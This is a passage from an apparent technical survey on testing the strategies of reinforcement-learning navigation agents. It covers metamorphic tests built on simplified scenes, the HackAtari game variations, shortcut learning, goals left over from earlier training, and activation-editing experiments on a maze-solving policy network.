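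Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Square and Goal map tests with a current agent. A repeat would take little compute and could settle several questions that the original left open. The tester would train several agents on mazes with loops, so that each had reason to compare routes. The tester would then record each trip on the minimal maps separately, noting the agent's first heading, which side the shorter route was on, and how many trips the agent had already made in that episode. If the agents took the shorter route on about half of first trips, rising to nearly all by the fifth, whichever way they faced, they would be using what they had learned of the map.

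## Removing hazards and cues: when failing an easier task proves a fault

Every route on the Square map leads to the goal, so an agent there can choose a bad route but can hardly fail. In a scene with traffic, pits or enemies it can fail, and the tester then has to determine whether any agent could have done better. A car boxed in by traffic, for example, may crash whatever its driver does. The tester could find out by working out the best possible policy, but this takes far too much computation in a large environment.

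In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022), Eniser, Gros and colleagues propose a test that takes less work: comparing how the agent does on a task and on an easier version of it. If the agent gets through heavy traffic but crashes after the tester removes one car, the crash must have been avoidable, because lighter traffic is no harder to drive in. Software testers call this kind of comparison metamorphic testing, and use it when nobody knows the right output for a single input. They use the term "oracle" for a rule for deciding whether a result counts as a fault.

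### The proof

Eniser and colleagues define a failure as entering a forbidden state, such as a collision. Other cars may join or leave the road at random, but the simulator draws these events from a random seed, so the tester can replay them exactly by reusing the seed. Scene t is a relaxation of scene s if, for every policy in s, there is a policy in t that succeeds under every seed for which the policy in s succeeds. For example, if t is a highway scene identical to s but with one car removed, the policy in t can make the decisions that the policy in s would have made with the missing car still there.

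Let F(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails in scene s, and F\*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve there. A policy has a fault in t if it fails there more often than necessary, that is, if F(π, t) > F\*(t). Now suppose that t relaxes s and that the agent fails more often in t than in s. Then

F(π, t) > F(π, s) ≥ F\*(s) ≥ F\*(t).

The tester has observed the first inequality. The next holds because no policy succeeds more often than the best one. The last follows from the definition, since the best policy for s has a counterpart in t that succeeds at least as often. The agent therefore has a fault in t, and the tester can show this without finding the best policy.

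If an agent crashes in 10% of runs with five cars ahead and in 30% with four, the best possible policy crashes in at most 10% of runs with four, so at least 20 percentage points of the agent's 30% crash rate were avoidable.

The same reasoning applies to a comparison of two single runs under one seed. This comparison is much faster but less conclusive, because a driver may make the best decision on average and still crash under one particular seed.

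In an environment without chance, the definition is so broad that any scene some policy can solve counts as a relaxation of every other scene. A tester with an ordinary grid maze can therefore skip the comparison and use a path-finding program to check quickly whether a route exists. If there is a route, some policy could have avoided the failure. The comparison is more useful where nobody can easily compute a solution, as in traffic or on rough ground.

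Navigation agents often fail by running out of time. Eniser and colleagues leave deadlines to later work, but a tester can include the number of remaining steps in the state. Running out of steps before reaching the goal then counts as entering a forbidden state.

### The test on three games

The researchers' program first collects a pool of varied situations by making random moves from earlier ones and keeping those that differ enough from the rest. It then does the following for each situation:

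1. It runs the agent under a fixed seed.
2. If the agent fails, the program makes the situation harder with one change, such as an extra car, and runs the agent again under the same seed. It tries up to 500 such changes. If the agent succeeds in any of the harder versions, the original failure was avoidable.
3. If the agent succeeds at first, the program tries up to 500 easier versions instead. Any failure in one of these was avoidable.

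Step 2 adds hazards and step 3 removes them, but both rely on the same proof. The researchers applied the method to three games with well-trained agents, searching each game eight times for 24 hours:

| Game | Change that makes it easier | Average number of faults found in step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, a two-lane road with traffic | Remove a car ahead | 71.2 |
| LunarLander, a spacecraft landing | Lower the ground, which gives more time | 59.1 |
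| BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot | Smooth the terrain | 13.3 |

Only Highway was small enough to calculate every avoidable failure exactly. It had 79.8 avoidable failures on average, and the comparisons in step 2 found about 89% of them. In LunarLander, a separate search showed that at least half of the agent's failures were unavoidable, so a tester who counted every crash as a fault would have wrongly blamed the agent for those.

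A slower version of the test compares failure rates, each estimated from 50 runs. It found 553.2 faults in Highway, where the exact calculation gave 588.7. This version can raise false alarms because it searches up to 500 harder situations for one with a lower estimate. Suppose an agent crashes in 10% of runs, both in a situation and in all its harder versions, and no policy could do better in the original. If 50 runs of the original give five crashes, each harder version has a 43% chance of giving fewer than five by luck, and at least one of ten versions almost certainly will. Eniser and colleagues leave proper confidence limits to future work, but a tester can rerun any suspicious pair of situations with new seeds.

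### Small steps or an empty room

Eniser and colleagues advise changing one thing at a time. An agent that copes with a situation will probably also cope with a much easier one, so a large simplification seldom exposes a fault. This fits the results of Dennis and colleagues, whose agents all did well in the Empty maze. Eniser and colleagues also warn that a policy may not carry over to a radically different task. A failure on such a task would still be avoidable, but the agent might have failed only because the scene was unfamiliar.

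An empty room is the largest simplification a tester can make, so it goes against this advice in both respects. But Eniser and colleagues want to find as many faults as possible. A tester who wants to identify an agent's strategy needs a scene in which the candidate strategies would lead the agent to different places, which may require a large change.

A tester can combine the two by starting with the empty room and working back. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in a room with 16 obstacles but fails once they are all gone. The tester next tries removing only eight. If the agent still succeeds, the tester removes four more, and if it fails, the tester puts four back. The change halves each time, so after four tests the tester has two rooms that differ by a single obstacle, and the agent succeeds in one and fails in the other. That obstacle is worth examining, because the agent may be using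 it as a landmark. Removing the obstacles in a different order might identify another one, because the agent may need only one of several.

### When removing a wall makes the task harder

The policies in the proof choose actions based on the complete state of the scene. Most navigation agents see only part of it, so a wall can be a landmark for them as well as an obstacle.

An agent starts at a random point, facing a random way, in a square room like the one Liu and Borisyuk simulated, with an invisible platform near one corner. It has no compass, but a short inner wall juts out from the middle of the north side. If the agent knows the room, it can use this wall to tell the four corners apart and go straight to the right one. If the tester removes the wall, even an agent with a perfect memory has to try the corners one after another, as in the box with four identical walls. It visits 2.5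 corners on average instead of one. If there is time for only two, the best possible success rate drops from 100% to 50%, although the tester has blocked no route and opened up some floor.

The proof fails at its last inequality. Among policies that use only what this agent can sense, the lowest failure probability is 0 with the inner wall and 0.5 without it, so the bare room is not an easier version of the original task for this agent.

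Applying the formal definition to one start at a time can make a failure count as a fault even when the agent lacked the information to succeed. From any given start, some fixed series of moves leads to the platform, so a policy exists that succeeds, but the agent cannot know which series to use. The tester should therefore average over all the starts that look alike to the agent, and compare the agent only with policies that have the same senses and memory.

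Whether removing something makes a task easier depends on what the agent can sense. Clearing the floor makes the task easier for the blind agent of Wijmans and colleagues, which knew where its goal was and could then walk straight there. The agents of Dennis and colleagues had a small field of view, so they had to search for the goal. An empty maze could have been harder for them in one respect, because obstacles help a searcher keep track of where it has been.

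Removing a wall can also hurt an agent that sees the whole environment. If the agent's moves sometimes slip sideways, a wall between its path and a pit prevents falls that no policy could avoid without the wall.

Whether or not the stripped-down room is a relaxation, the tester can show that an agent's failures there were avoidable by finding one policy with the same senses that does well in it. The tester can write this policy by hand or train a second agent in the room. If the second agent fails in 5% of runs and the first in 60%, at least 55 percentage points of the first agent's failure rate were avoidable.

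### Atari games with the danger removed

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made much larger changes than Eniser and colleagues recommend. They worked with Atari 2600 video games, a standard test for reinforcement learning. The games' source code is not public, so their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in memory while a game is running. It can stop cars, recolour players or remove enemies, and it offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

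The researchers tested six kinds of agent, each trained for 200 million frames on the original games only. The main comparison covered 17 games and 32 variations. One sentence in the paper gives the number of variations as 30, but the full list has 32.

They also recruited people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each, in that order. The analysis includes 128 of the 160 participants. The researchers excluded the rest because they stopped playing, skipped a phase or had technical trouble.

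The table shows four of the variations. In Kangaroo, the player climbs to a lost joey past monkeys that punch and throw coconuts. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road as often as possible. Seaquest is an underwater game with enemies. DQN, PPO and IMPALA are three of the six agents, each named after its training method. Each cell gives the score on the original game, then on the variation.

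| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest without enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Freeway with all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong with a less active opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games they played. IMPALA's scores fell less than those of the other five agents, but its score relative to random play still fell by more than half in ten of those games. Agents that received a list of the objects on the screen instead of a picture handled colour changes well, but generally not changes to the game itself.

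Large simplifications can therefore expose failures, at least in agents trained on a single game. The results also vary more than the averages suggest. HackAtari has a second Freeway variation with stopped cars, which, judging by its name, stop at the edge of the screen. PPO scored 39 in it, more than in the original game, while IMPALA scored only 11. So the lack of movement can't explain PPO's low score in the first variation. The positions of the stopped cars must matter too, and according to HackAtari's documentation, the first variation moves some of them to set places.

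A score of 0 in Freeway is also consistent with more than one strategy. The chicken might wait at the kerb for a gap between moving cars, or it might keep walking into the same parked car. Plotting its position over time would show which it did.

### Does easier for people mean easier for the agent?

Blüml and colleagues define a simplification as a change that leaves people's scores the same or higher. They argue that if people adapt easily, a drop in an agent's score is due to flawed learning rather than a harder task. They list as a limitation that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, which can make a drop hard to interpret.

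The human scores support part of this argument. A player who watches the screen can score about 2,400 in Kangaroo without the monkeys, so the agents' scores of nearly 0 were avoidable. Similarly, when a second agent succeeds in a stripped-down room, it shows that the first agent's failure there was avoidable.

But they do not show that the whole drop was avoidable. Punching monkeys earns points in Kangaroo, so removing the monkeys removes a source of points as well as a danger. DQN scored about 2,400 points less than people did without monkeys, but nobody has shown that it could have kept its original 9,669. Eniser and colleagues avoid this problem because they count only whether the agent fails, so any points lost by removing a car cannot make a safe drive count as a crash.

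People and agents may also get different information from the same screen. The PPO agents saw it in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. When the researchers coloured the player's boxer red in a boxing game, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1. A person can easily tell the two boxers apart by colour, but they might look much more alike in grey. If so, this change is like taking away the inner wall in the square room, and some of the drop may have been unavoidable for an agent with this view.

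The human comparison also has weaknesses. Everyone played the variation last, so practice may have raised the scores. Practice is unlikely to explain the fivefold increase in Kangaroo, but it could explain the small gain in Pong. The game description that the paper reproduces for Freeway includes the line "All cars are stopped", so some players may have had advance notice of the change, which the agents did not get.

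Some variations are not easier. The Bank Heist variation replaces two banks with police cars that constantly chase the player, and people did slightly worse on it. Their scores fell further on the Ms. Pac-Man variation, which uses a new maze. The researchers suggest that people may have been tired, or may have memorised routes through the old maze and so overfitted too.

### Removing a cue that the agent could do without

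The clearest example of a shortcut in this study is in Pong. The computer's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Quentin Delfosse and colleagues had found in earlier work that agents learned to rely on the opponent's paddle. Maps of the parts of the picture that mattered to an agent's decisions did not reveal this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that follows the ball.

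HackAtari tests whether agents rely on the opponent's paddle by holding it still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The opponent is no stronger than before and the ball stays visible, so an agent that watched the ball would play as well as it did in the original game. Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily, with DQN falling to about the level human beginners reached in the original game. The sixth, IMPALA, fell from 9 to 6, a drop small enough to be chance, so it may have relied on the paddle less or not at all.

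The Pong test is better than removing the inner wall from the square room, where the agent had no other way to tell the corners apart. In Pong, the agent could still find everything it needed elsewhere on the screen. Before removing a cue, a tester should therefore check what information would remain.

Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024), in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, deliberately built a shortcut into their agent's training. The agent had to find one of nine kinds of object, such as a fridge or a bed, in simulated houses with a kitchen, a bedroom and a living room. In all 20 training houses, the kitchen walls were red, the bedroom walls green and the living-room walls blue. So that nothing else varied in appearance, the researchers made all objects of each kind look the same and removed the windows and wall decorations.

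They tested the agent in five new layouts, first with the familiar colours and then with one, two or three rooms repainted, using 1,080 episodes for each set. The layouts were the same in every set, so longer routes could not explain a drop in performance. In "deceptive" houses, the colour that had marked the target's room appears on a different room, while in the other repainted houses it appears nowhere. An agent that missed its usual cue might search at random in both kinds of house, but one that followed the colour would go to the wrong room in the deceptive houses.

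The agent's success rate fell by 69% when the colours changed. In one illustrated example, an agent looking for a sofa passes the living room, which is now green, and goes to the blue bedroom. The researchers conclude that it had learned to search for the wall colour that went with the object.

A longer journal version, *Language-Based Augmentation to Mitigate Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, looks for the cause in the visual features that the agent's network receives. The researchers trained a small classifier to name the room from these features, using the same biased colours. When tested on rooms in unfamiliar colours, the classifier gave answers that depended heavily on wall colour. Such features make colour easy to learn from.

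Some loss may have been unavoidable. Wall colour had been a reliable sign of the right room, visible from a distance, and an agent without it may have to search for longer. But the furniture still shows which room is which, and a modified agent lost only 23%. During training, the researchers had altered this agent's visual features at each step to mimic a different wall colour, by adding the difference between the network's representations of two phrases, such as "blue wall" and "red wall". The agent also had a slightly different design, so the change in training may not explain all of the improvement. The design difference hardly affects whether the larger loss was avoidable, since both agents saw the houses through the same kind of camera.

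### Tools for comparison tests

Eniser and colleagues designed their simplifications by hand. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derive them automatically for planning problems. Their program looks for pairs of situations where every move available in one has a counterpart in the other, and where this remains true after each move. This method found faults much faster than searching for better plans, but it requires a complete model of the rules, which a tester seldom has for a three-dimensional house.

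*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for ordinary simulators that can change a scene at the start of an episode or at any step, without the tester having to rewrite the simulator. Gross and colleagues used it to repeat the method of Eniser and colleagues on Cart Pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They made the task easier by starting the pole closer to upright, and found over 100 cases in which the agent succeeded with the larger tilt but failed with the smaller one.

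Even here, the tester has to check that the change makes the task easier. For example, a pole that leans left while swinging right may be about to come to rest upright, but with less lean and the same speed, it would swing past. Gimitest cannot yet run tests in parallel, and its developers have not studied it with environments that depend on separate simulators, such as those for self-driving cars.

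Other tools compare whole routes, so they can find problems in successful runs too. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, start from rules that an ideal planner would obey. Removing obstacles from its path, for example, should never make its plan longer. They tested four planning models in simulated homes with four other rules:

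- sending the agent towards another object first should not shorten the whole trip;
- neither should making it perform a pointless action along the way;
- a stricter condition for success should not make the task quicker;
- changing the lighting or the furniture's material should not reveal a shorter route.

On average, the models broke the rule in 31.9% of the tests. In one case, an agent took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when the researchers added a stop on the way.

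The shorter trip proves that a better route existed, but not that the agent should have known about it. An agent that has never seen the house has to search, and a detour may take it past the right door by chance. As with the hidden platform, a fair test would average over many houses that look the same from the starting point. If detours shorten the search on average, the agent searches badly.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, compare the paths of robot arms that follow instructions such as "pick the apple". They ran 9,320 pairs of tests with five models. Some changes should leave the path almost the same, such as adding an object far from the target, dimming the light or replacing "pick" with "grab". Others should alter it. If the tester moves the apple by a distance d, the path should change by between αd and βd. The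 tester chooses α and β beforehand so that a robot fails if it ignores the move or overreacts to it.

The test uses the Fréchet distance to measure how far apart two paths are. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never turning back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish. A robot rarely follows exactly the same path twice, so the tester has to decide how large a difference to tolerate. The variation between repeated runs of the unchanged scene gives a sensible minimum.

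This kind of comparison requires no score or goal, so it also works in a room without cheese. A tester could record the mouse's path there, remove one inner wall that the mouse never touched, and run the mouse again from the same start. If the new path differs from the first by much more than repeated runs in the unchanged room differ from each other, the mouse was responding to that wall.

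## Checking the interpretation against training history and network activity

An agent's path through a probe environment can show what the agent responds to, but not how the response arose or what happens in the network when it occurs. A tester can look for further evidence in the agent's training and in the network itself. If a mouse goes to the corner because the cheese was always there during training, mice trained with the cheese in other places should go there less. The tester can also read the numbers the network computes and change them while the agent is running. Either check can produce evidence against a proposed strategy, even one that fits every path in the probe environments.

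### Widening the region where the cheese appears

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of mice with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region at the top right, which ranged from 1 by 1 to 16 by 16 squares across the series. They then tested the mice with cheese anywhere in the maze. Mice trained with larger regions did better, as expected if the fixed position had taught them to go to the corner. If something else drew the network to the top right, such as a quirk in how it processes the edges of the picture, widening the region might have made no difference.

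The change was slow, however. Once the region is larger than one square, going to the corner no longer always leads to the cheese, but the mice kept relying on position until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that the mice trained with 1-by-1 and 2-by-2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 block. Distance from the corner still mattered even for the mouse trained with a 15-by-15 region. That region covers 36% of the largest mazes and all of any maze up to 15 by 15, so in those smaller mazes the cheese could be anywhere during training.

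These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, that study includes only one network for each region size, so a difference between neighbouring sizes could be due to the random seed. The trend across the whole range is better evidence. Second, widening the region also shortens some routes, because it puts some cheese closer to the start. A tester could check whether this matters by training another group with the cheese always in the corner and starting points chosen to give the same mixture of route lengths. If those mice still ran to the corner, shorter routes could not explain the improvement.

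### A shorter route that was seldom open

Training history can also show whether an agent is unable to do something or just had little reason to learn it. Dhiman and colleagues' agent, for example, took the shorter route on the Square map only about half the time, but its training mazes probably had no loops.

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied how often a shortcut was open to agents during training. Each agent started in the lower part of a square arena and had to reach an invisible target in the top-right corner, at the end of a corridor along the top. It could always take a long way round to the corridor's entrance. A gap in the middle of the corridor wall offered a shorter route, but a pink wall blocked the gap in all but a fixed share of training episodes.

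The researchers saved copies of each agent at 36 points in training and tested every copy in 50 episodes with the gap open and 50 with it closed, always from the same starting positions. By the end of training, agents that had encountered an open gap in 10% of training episodes used it about half the time when it was open, while those that had encountered one in 30% or more used it nearly every time.

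All the agents quickly learned the long way, so tests with the gap closed could not distinguish them. The average training score would also have shown little difference, because an agent that meets an open gap in 10% of episodes and ignores half of those gaps takes an unnecessarily long route in only 5% of episodes.

Every agent had the same network design and learning method, so the low figure cannot mean that such networks are unable to learn the shorter route. Each agent trained for six million steps after it began to succeed, and Liu and Borisyuk think that with more training all of them might eventually use every open gap.

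The difference could be because agents that rarely met an open gap had too little practice with it, or because their habit of going the long way made the gap harder to learn. A tester could separate these explanations by comparing agents after the same number of open-gap episodes instead of the same number of steps. If the 10% agents then used the gap as often as the others, practice alone would explain the result. The effect does not seem to be simply proportional to practice, since agents that met an open gap in 20% of episodes learned more like those at 50% or 80% than like those at 10%.

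### Goals left over from earlier training

Some agents train on several tasks in turn, and their latest score may not show what they learned first. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in random 8-by-8 mazes. Some agents trained on a single object for three million steps. Others did the same and then trained on a second object for three million more. In some versions, the maze also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

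The researchers tested each agent's preferences by placing it in mazes with two objects and recording which it reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, including some with shapes that had never appeared in training, and ran each agent for 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For each agent, the researchers scored every object using Elo, the rating system used in chess. An agent should choose an object with a 200-point lead about 76% of the time. Scores calculated from three-quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

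The scores in that figure come from the agent's own choices in other mazes, so they do not show that training history explains the preferences. Brown and Young tested training history with a second model, which predicted an agent's choices from the objects it had trained on. This model was correct 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage of training. In episodes where the agent reached one of the objects, the figures were 79.0% and 71.7%. These percentages come from the agents used to fit the model, but its errors were only slightly larger on held-out agents.

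The advantage over the last-stage version suggests that early goals persist, and the agents' preferences are more direct evidence of this. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the cross. The two-stage agents trained without distractors showed the same pattern on average.

The model suggests a reason. It gives each object a value and assumes that training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed ceiling. Other objects gain or lose value according to how similar they are to the goal:

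change in an object's value = (ceiling − goal's value before training) × s(object, goal) / s(goal, goal)

In this formula, s measures similarity, which the researchers estimated from the agents' choices. A blue diamond has little in common with a red cross, so training on the red cross hardly affects the diamond's value. With the researchers' estimates, the diamond loses only about 9% of the value it had gained. There are no blue diamonds in the second stage, so the agent is never penalized for still preferring them.

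The formula also predicts that a shared feature can hinder learning a new one. Training on a red diamond supplies nearly half the value that a red cross needs to reach the ceiling, which leaves less to learn when the red cross becomes the goal. Brown and Young found this effect. An agent trained first on another red object and then on the red cross valued red more strongly, but crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

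In such cases training order affected the agent's preferences, though it mattered little overall. A version of the model without training order was still correct 87.1% of the time. A tester who knew only about the red cross would have no reason to include a blue diamond in the probe environments, so testers should find out every goal an agent has trained on, even if the order is unknown, and include objects from earlier stages.

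Preferences found in one set of agents may not hold for another. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a mouse trained to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training sequence, so the averages across many sequences are more reliable than the blue diamond example.

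### Training that seeks out the exceptions

A tester who suspects that an agent learned a shortcut because training included too few exceptions can add more exceptions and see whether the shortcut disappears. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this without choosing the exceptions by hand. They compared ordinary training on random mazes with two methods that store mazes where the agent has high regret and return to them often. One method only replays the stored mazes, while the other, ACCEL, also alters them to make new ones.

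When the cheese lay outside the corner in only 1% of the generated mazes, ordinary training didn't teach the mice to go to the cheese, but the regret-based methods did. The most effective combination was ACCEL with a path-finding program that calculated the best possible return in each maze. It prevented most of the error at every percentage tested, even when the cheese lay outside the corner in only one maze in 100,000.

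The researchers also recorded which mazes the agents trained on. Mazes with cheese outside the corner were more common among these than among the mazes the generator produced. This makes it more likely that training on these exceptions fixed the problem, rather than the selected mazes simply being harder and giving the agents better practice.

Because some of the test mazes had no solution, the researchers trained other mice only on mazes with the cheese outside the corner, to show how high a score to expect. They also tested one mouse from each type of training in 122 mazes with the same walls but different cheese positions. Mice trained with the better methods, or with more exceptions, reached the cheese in more of these positions.

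The approach can fail if the estimate of regret is poor. Without a program to calculate the best possible return, the researchers used the highest return the agent had achieved in that maze. Suppose a maze has three chests, but the agent has never opened more than one. Its latest return equals its best so far, so the estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training, and it did not select more of the mazes that would have exposed the agent's preference for keys.

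If an unwanted behaviour survives this kind of training, the tester should first check whether the agent met enough exceptions. The result is evidence against the suspected cause only if the agent did.

Retraining also creates a new agent. To find out how an existing agent works, the tester has to examine its own network.

### Replacing the activity of eleven channels

The layers of the mouse's network that process the picture of the maze each produce a set of grids, called channels. Each number in a grid is an activation. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* identifies 11 channels that seem to track the cheese. The researchers picked them out by eye because their high values moved when the cheese moved.

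A pattern like this could be irrelevant to what the mouse does, so the researchers tested whether it affected the mouse's choices:

1. They ran the network on a maze and noted the most likely action at the decision square.
2. They ran it on a second maze and saved the activations of the 11 channels.
3. They ran it on the first maze again, but replaced the activations of those channels with the saved ones before the later layers did their work.

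If the channels affect behaviour by carrying the position of the cheese, the replacement should matter only when the second maze has its cheese somewhere else. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched.

The 11% shows that the channels also affect the mouse in other ways, perhaps because they carry some information about the walls. The 40% does not measure how much of the mouse's cheese-seeking depends on these channels. Even if they carried the cheese position perfectly, the action would not change every time, because the old and new positions may lie in the same direction from the decision square, and because the mouse ignores some cheese far from the corner.

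Replacing any 11 channels might disturb the network, so the researchers also tried 11 chosen at random. In this experiment they measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese at random |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that seem to track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

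The position of the cheese mattered only for the channels that seemed to track it. The changes were small, perhaps because the average includes many squares where the mouse would take the same route to either destination. Even so, the researchers considered the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if the 11 channels carried only the cheese position. They also noted that they may have picked channels with an unusually large effect on the mouse's actions, in which case a random set is not an ideal comparison.

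### Changing a single activation

The researchers also tried writing a false cheese position into the network by setting a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even when this meant ignoring the real cheese.

The edit gave only partial control over the mouse. It worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored the false position, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average normalised path probability to the chosen square was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. Real cheese draws the mouse more strongly than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

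The value of +5.5 came from trial and error on one maze, and a value chosen for its effect may push the network into a state it seldom reaches by itself. Replacing whole channels with activations from another maze partly avoids this problem, since those activations all came from an ordinary run. The two experiments therefore support each other, and both suggest that the channels help direct the mouse to the cheese.

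Another experiment altered all 128 channels at once. The researchers ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and calculated the difference in activations. Subtracting this difference from the network's activations in 100 mazes made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes it behaved as though the cheese were hidden, but in a few it did not. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more often. A difference calculated in one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position.

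The researchers made a similar edit for the corner, using the difference in network activity between a maze and a version whose corridors reached higher up. Adding this difference made the mouse more likely to go to the top right, but subtracting it did not make it less likely. When they applied both edits together, the mouse ignored the cheese and was drawn more strongly to the corner. This suggests that cheese and the corner influence the mouse at least partly through separate activity, which fits the conclusion from the behavioural tests that the mouse does not have one fixed goal.

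### Agents without vision

The blind agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained follow walls, even though their reward favours quick arrival and the quickest path is usually straighter. The researchers suggested that the agents do this because they can find obstacles only by bumping into them and have to cope with unfamiliar houses.

The researchers tested the second idea by changing the training. The agent that had memorised a single house did not follow walls, so blindness alone does not produce the habit.

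To test the first idea, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision. The agent has no collision sensor, but it can sense its own movement, so it could infer a collision when a step forward takes it less far than usual. The classifier was right 98% of the time on data not used in training. A classifier using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers was still right 96% of the time.

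Wall-following does not fully explain these agents' behavior. The researchers compared them with a simple program that heads for the goal and, when it meets a wall, follows it until it can get past. They told the program which way to turn at each wall. It always reached the goal, but its SPL was 46%, compared with 62.9% for the blind agent, so the agent must be doing something more efficient than this version of wall-following.

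The agent's memory is part of the explanation. When the researchers limited it to the latest observation, the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. This shows that the agent uses information from much earlier steps, but it doesn't show what that information is.

The researchers also trained a separate program to reconstruct a map from the memory. The map showed in surprising detail which parts of the house were open floor. To test whether the memory could help an agent navigate, they let one agent travel to a goal, copied its memory into a second agent and sent the second agent on the same journey. The second agent did far better than it would have without the copied memory, and it usually skipped the first agent's detours.

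This is stronger evidence than the map alone, because the copied memory changed what the second agent did. But the experiment copies the whole memory, so it can't show that the second agent used the map. Wijmans and colleagues found that the memory tends to lose detours, and they think this partly explains the shorter routes. An agent could skip a detour because its memory no longer includes it, without comparing routes on a map.

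### A robot in a real building

Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, combined changes in training with tests of the network's activity. Their study covers 262 episodes with a real robot in a real building. The robot had a camera and distance sensors and had to reach a point given by its coordinates. Its policy came from reinforcement learning in a simulator, and the researchers varied how the simulated robot moved during training:

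| Movement in training | Success in a simulated copy of the building | Success in the real building |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps forward 25 cm or turns 10 degrees at a time | 10% | 0% |
| Chooses a speed and reaches it instantly | 25% | 10% |
| Chooses a speed and reaches it gradually, like the real robot | 100% | 92.5% |

The simulated copy used realistic movement for all three agents. The two columns are not quite comparable, because the robot had to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in simulation but only within a metre in the real building. The last two agents chose from the same 28 combinations of speed and turning, so the way the simulated robot responded to commands probably explains most of the gap between them.

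The researchers tested whether the third agent had learned to predict its own motion or relied on its sensors to find out where it was. In simulation, they changed how the robot responded to commands, for example by making it slower to reach the chosen speed. Separately, they corrupted the position readings from its wheels. The agent coped well with the movement changes but did much worse with bad readings. So it relied heavily on the readings, but the researchers also found evidence that the network predicts the robot's motion and uses the sensors to correct the prediction.

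Janny and colleagues also examined the agent's memory and found information about the building's layout and the area the robot had already explored, along with fairly precise plans for the next stretch of its route. They found that the network's estimate of future reward was related to longer-term planning. These results show that such information can be present in a working robot as well as in a simulated mouse. As with the blind agent's map, though, the robot may not use the information found in its memory to steer.

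### When behaviour and network activity agree

Behaviour and network activity can mislead a tester in different ways. Two strategies may produce the same path in every room the tester tries, and a pattern in the network may have no effect on the path. If both kinds of evidence support the same strategy, fewer other explanations remain.

Suppose a mouse turns into a side branch whenever there is cheese at the end. It may be responding to the cheese, or it may have learned to enter branches of a certain shape, which happen to contain cheese in the tester's mazes. In the experiment with the 11 channels, the mouse often changed direction when the cheese signal changed but the walls in the picture stayed the same, which is hard to explain if only the walls matter.

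The network activity also matches the behavioural tests in some details. In those tests, the mouse was less likely to take cheese that was far from the corner. In the examples shown, replacing the activity in the 11 channels with activity from a maze with cheese near the corner sent the mouse to that cheese's position. When the activity came from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored that position and usually went to the top right. A tester who knew the behavioural rule could have predicted this.

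Network activity can also suggest the wrong strategy if the tester looks at only one part of the network. In the CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the critic's estimates favoured the end wall, but the agent kept going through it. The tester has to run the agent to find out whether the part being studied determines the agent's behaviour.

### What a decodable map does not prove

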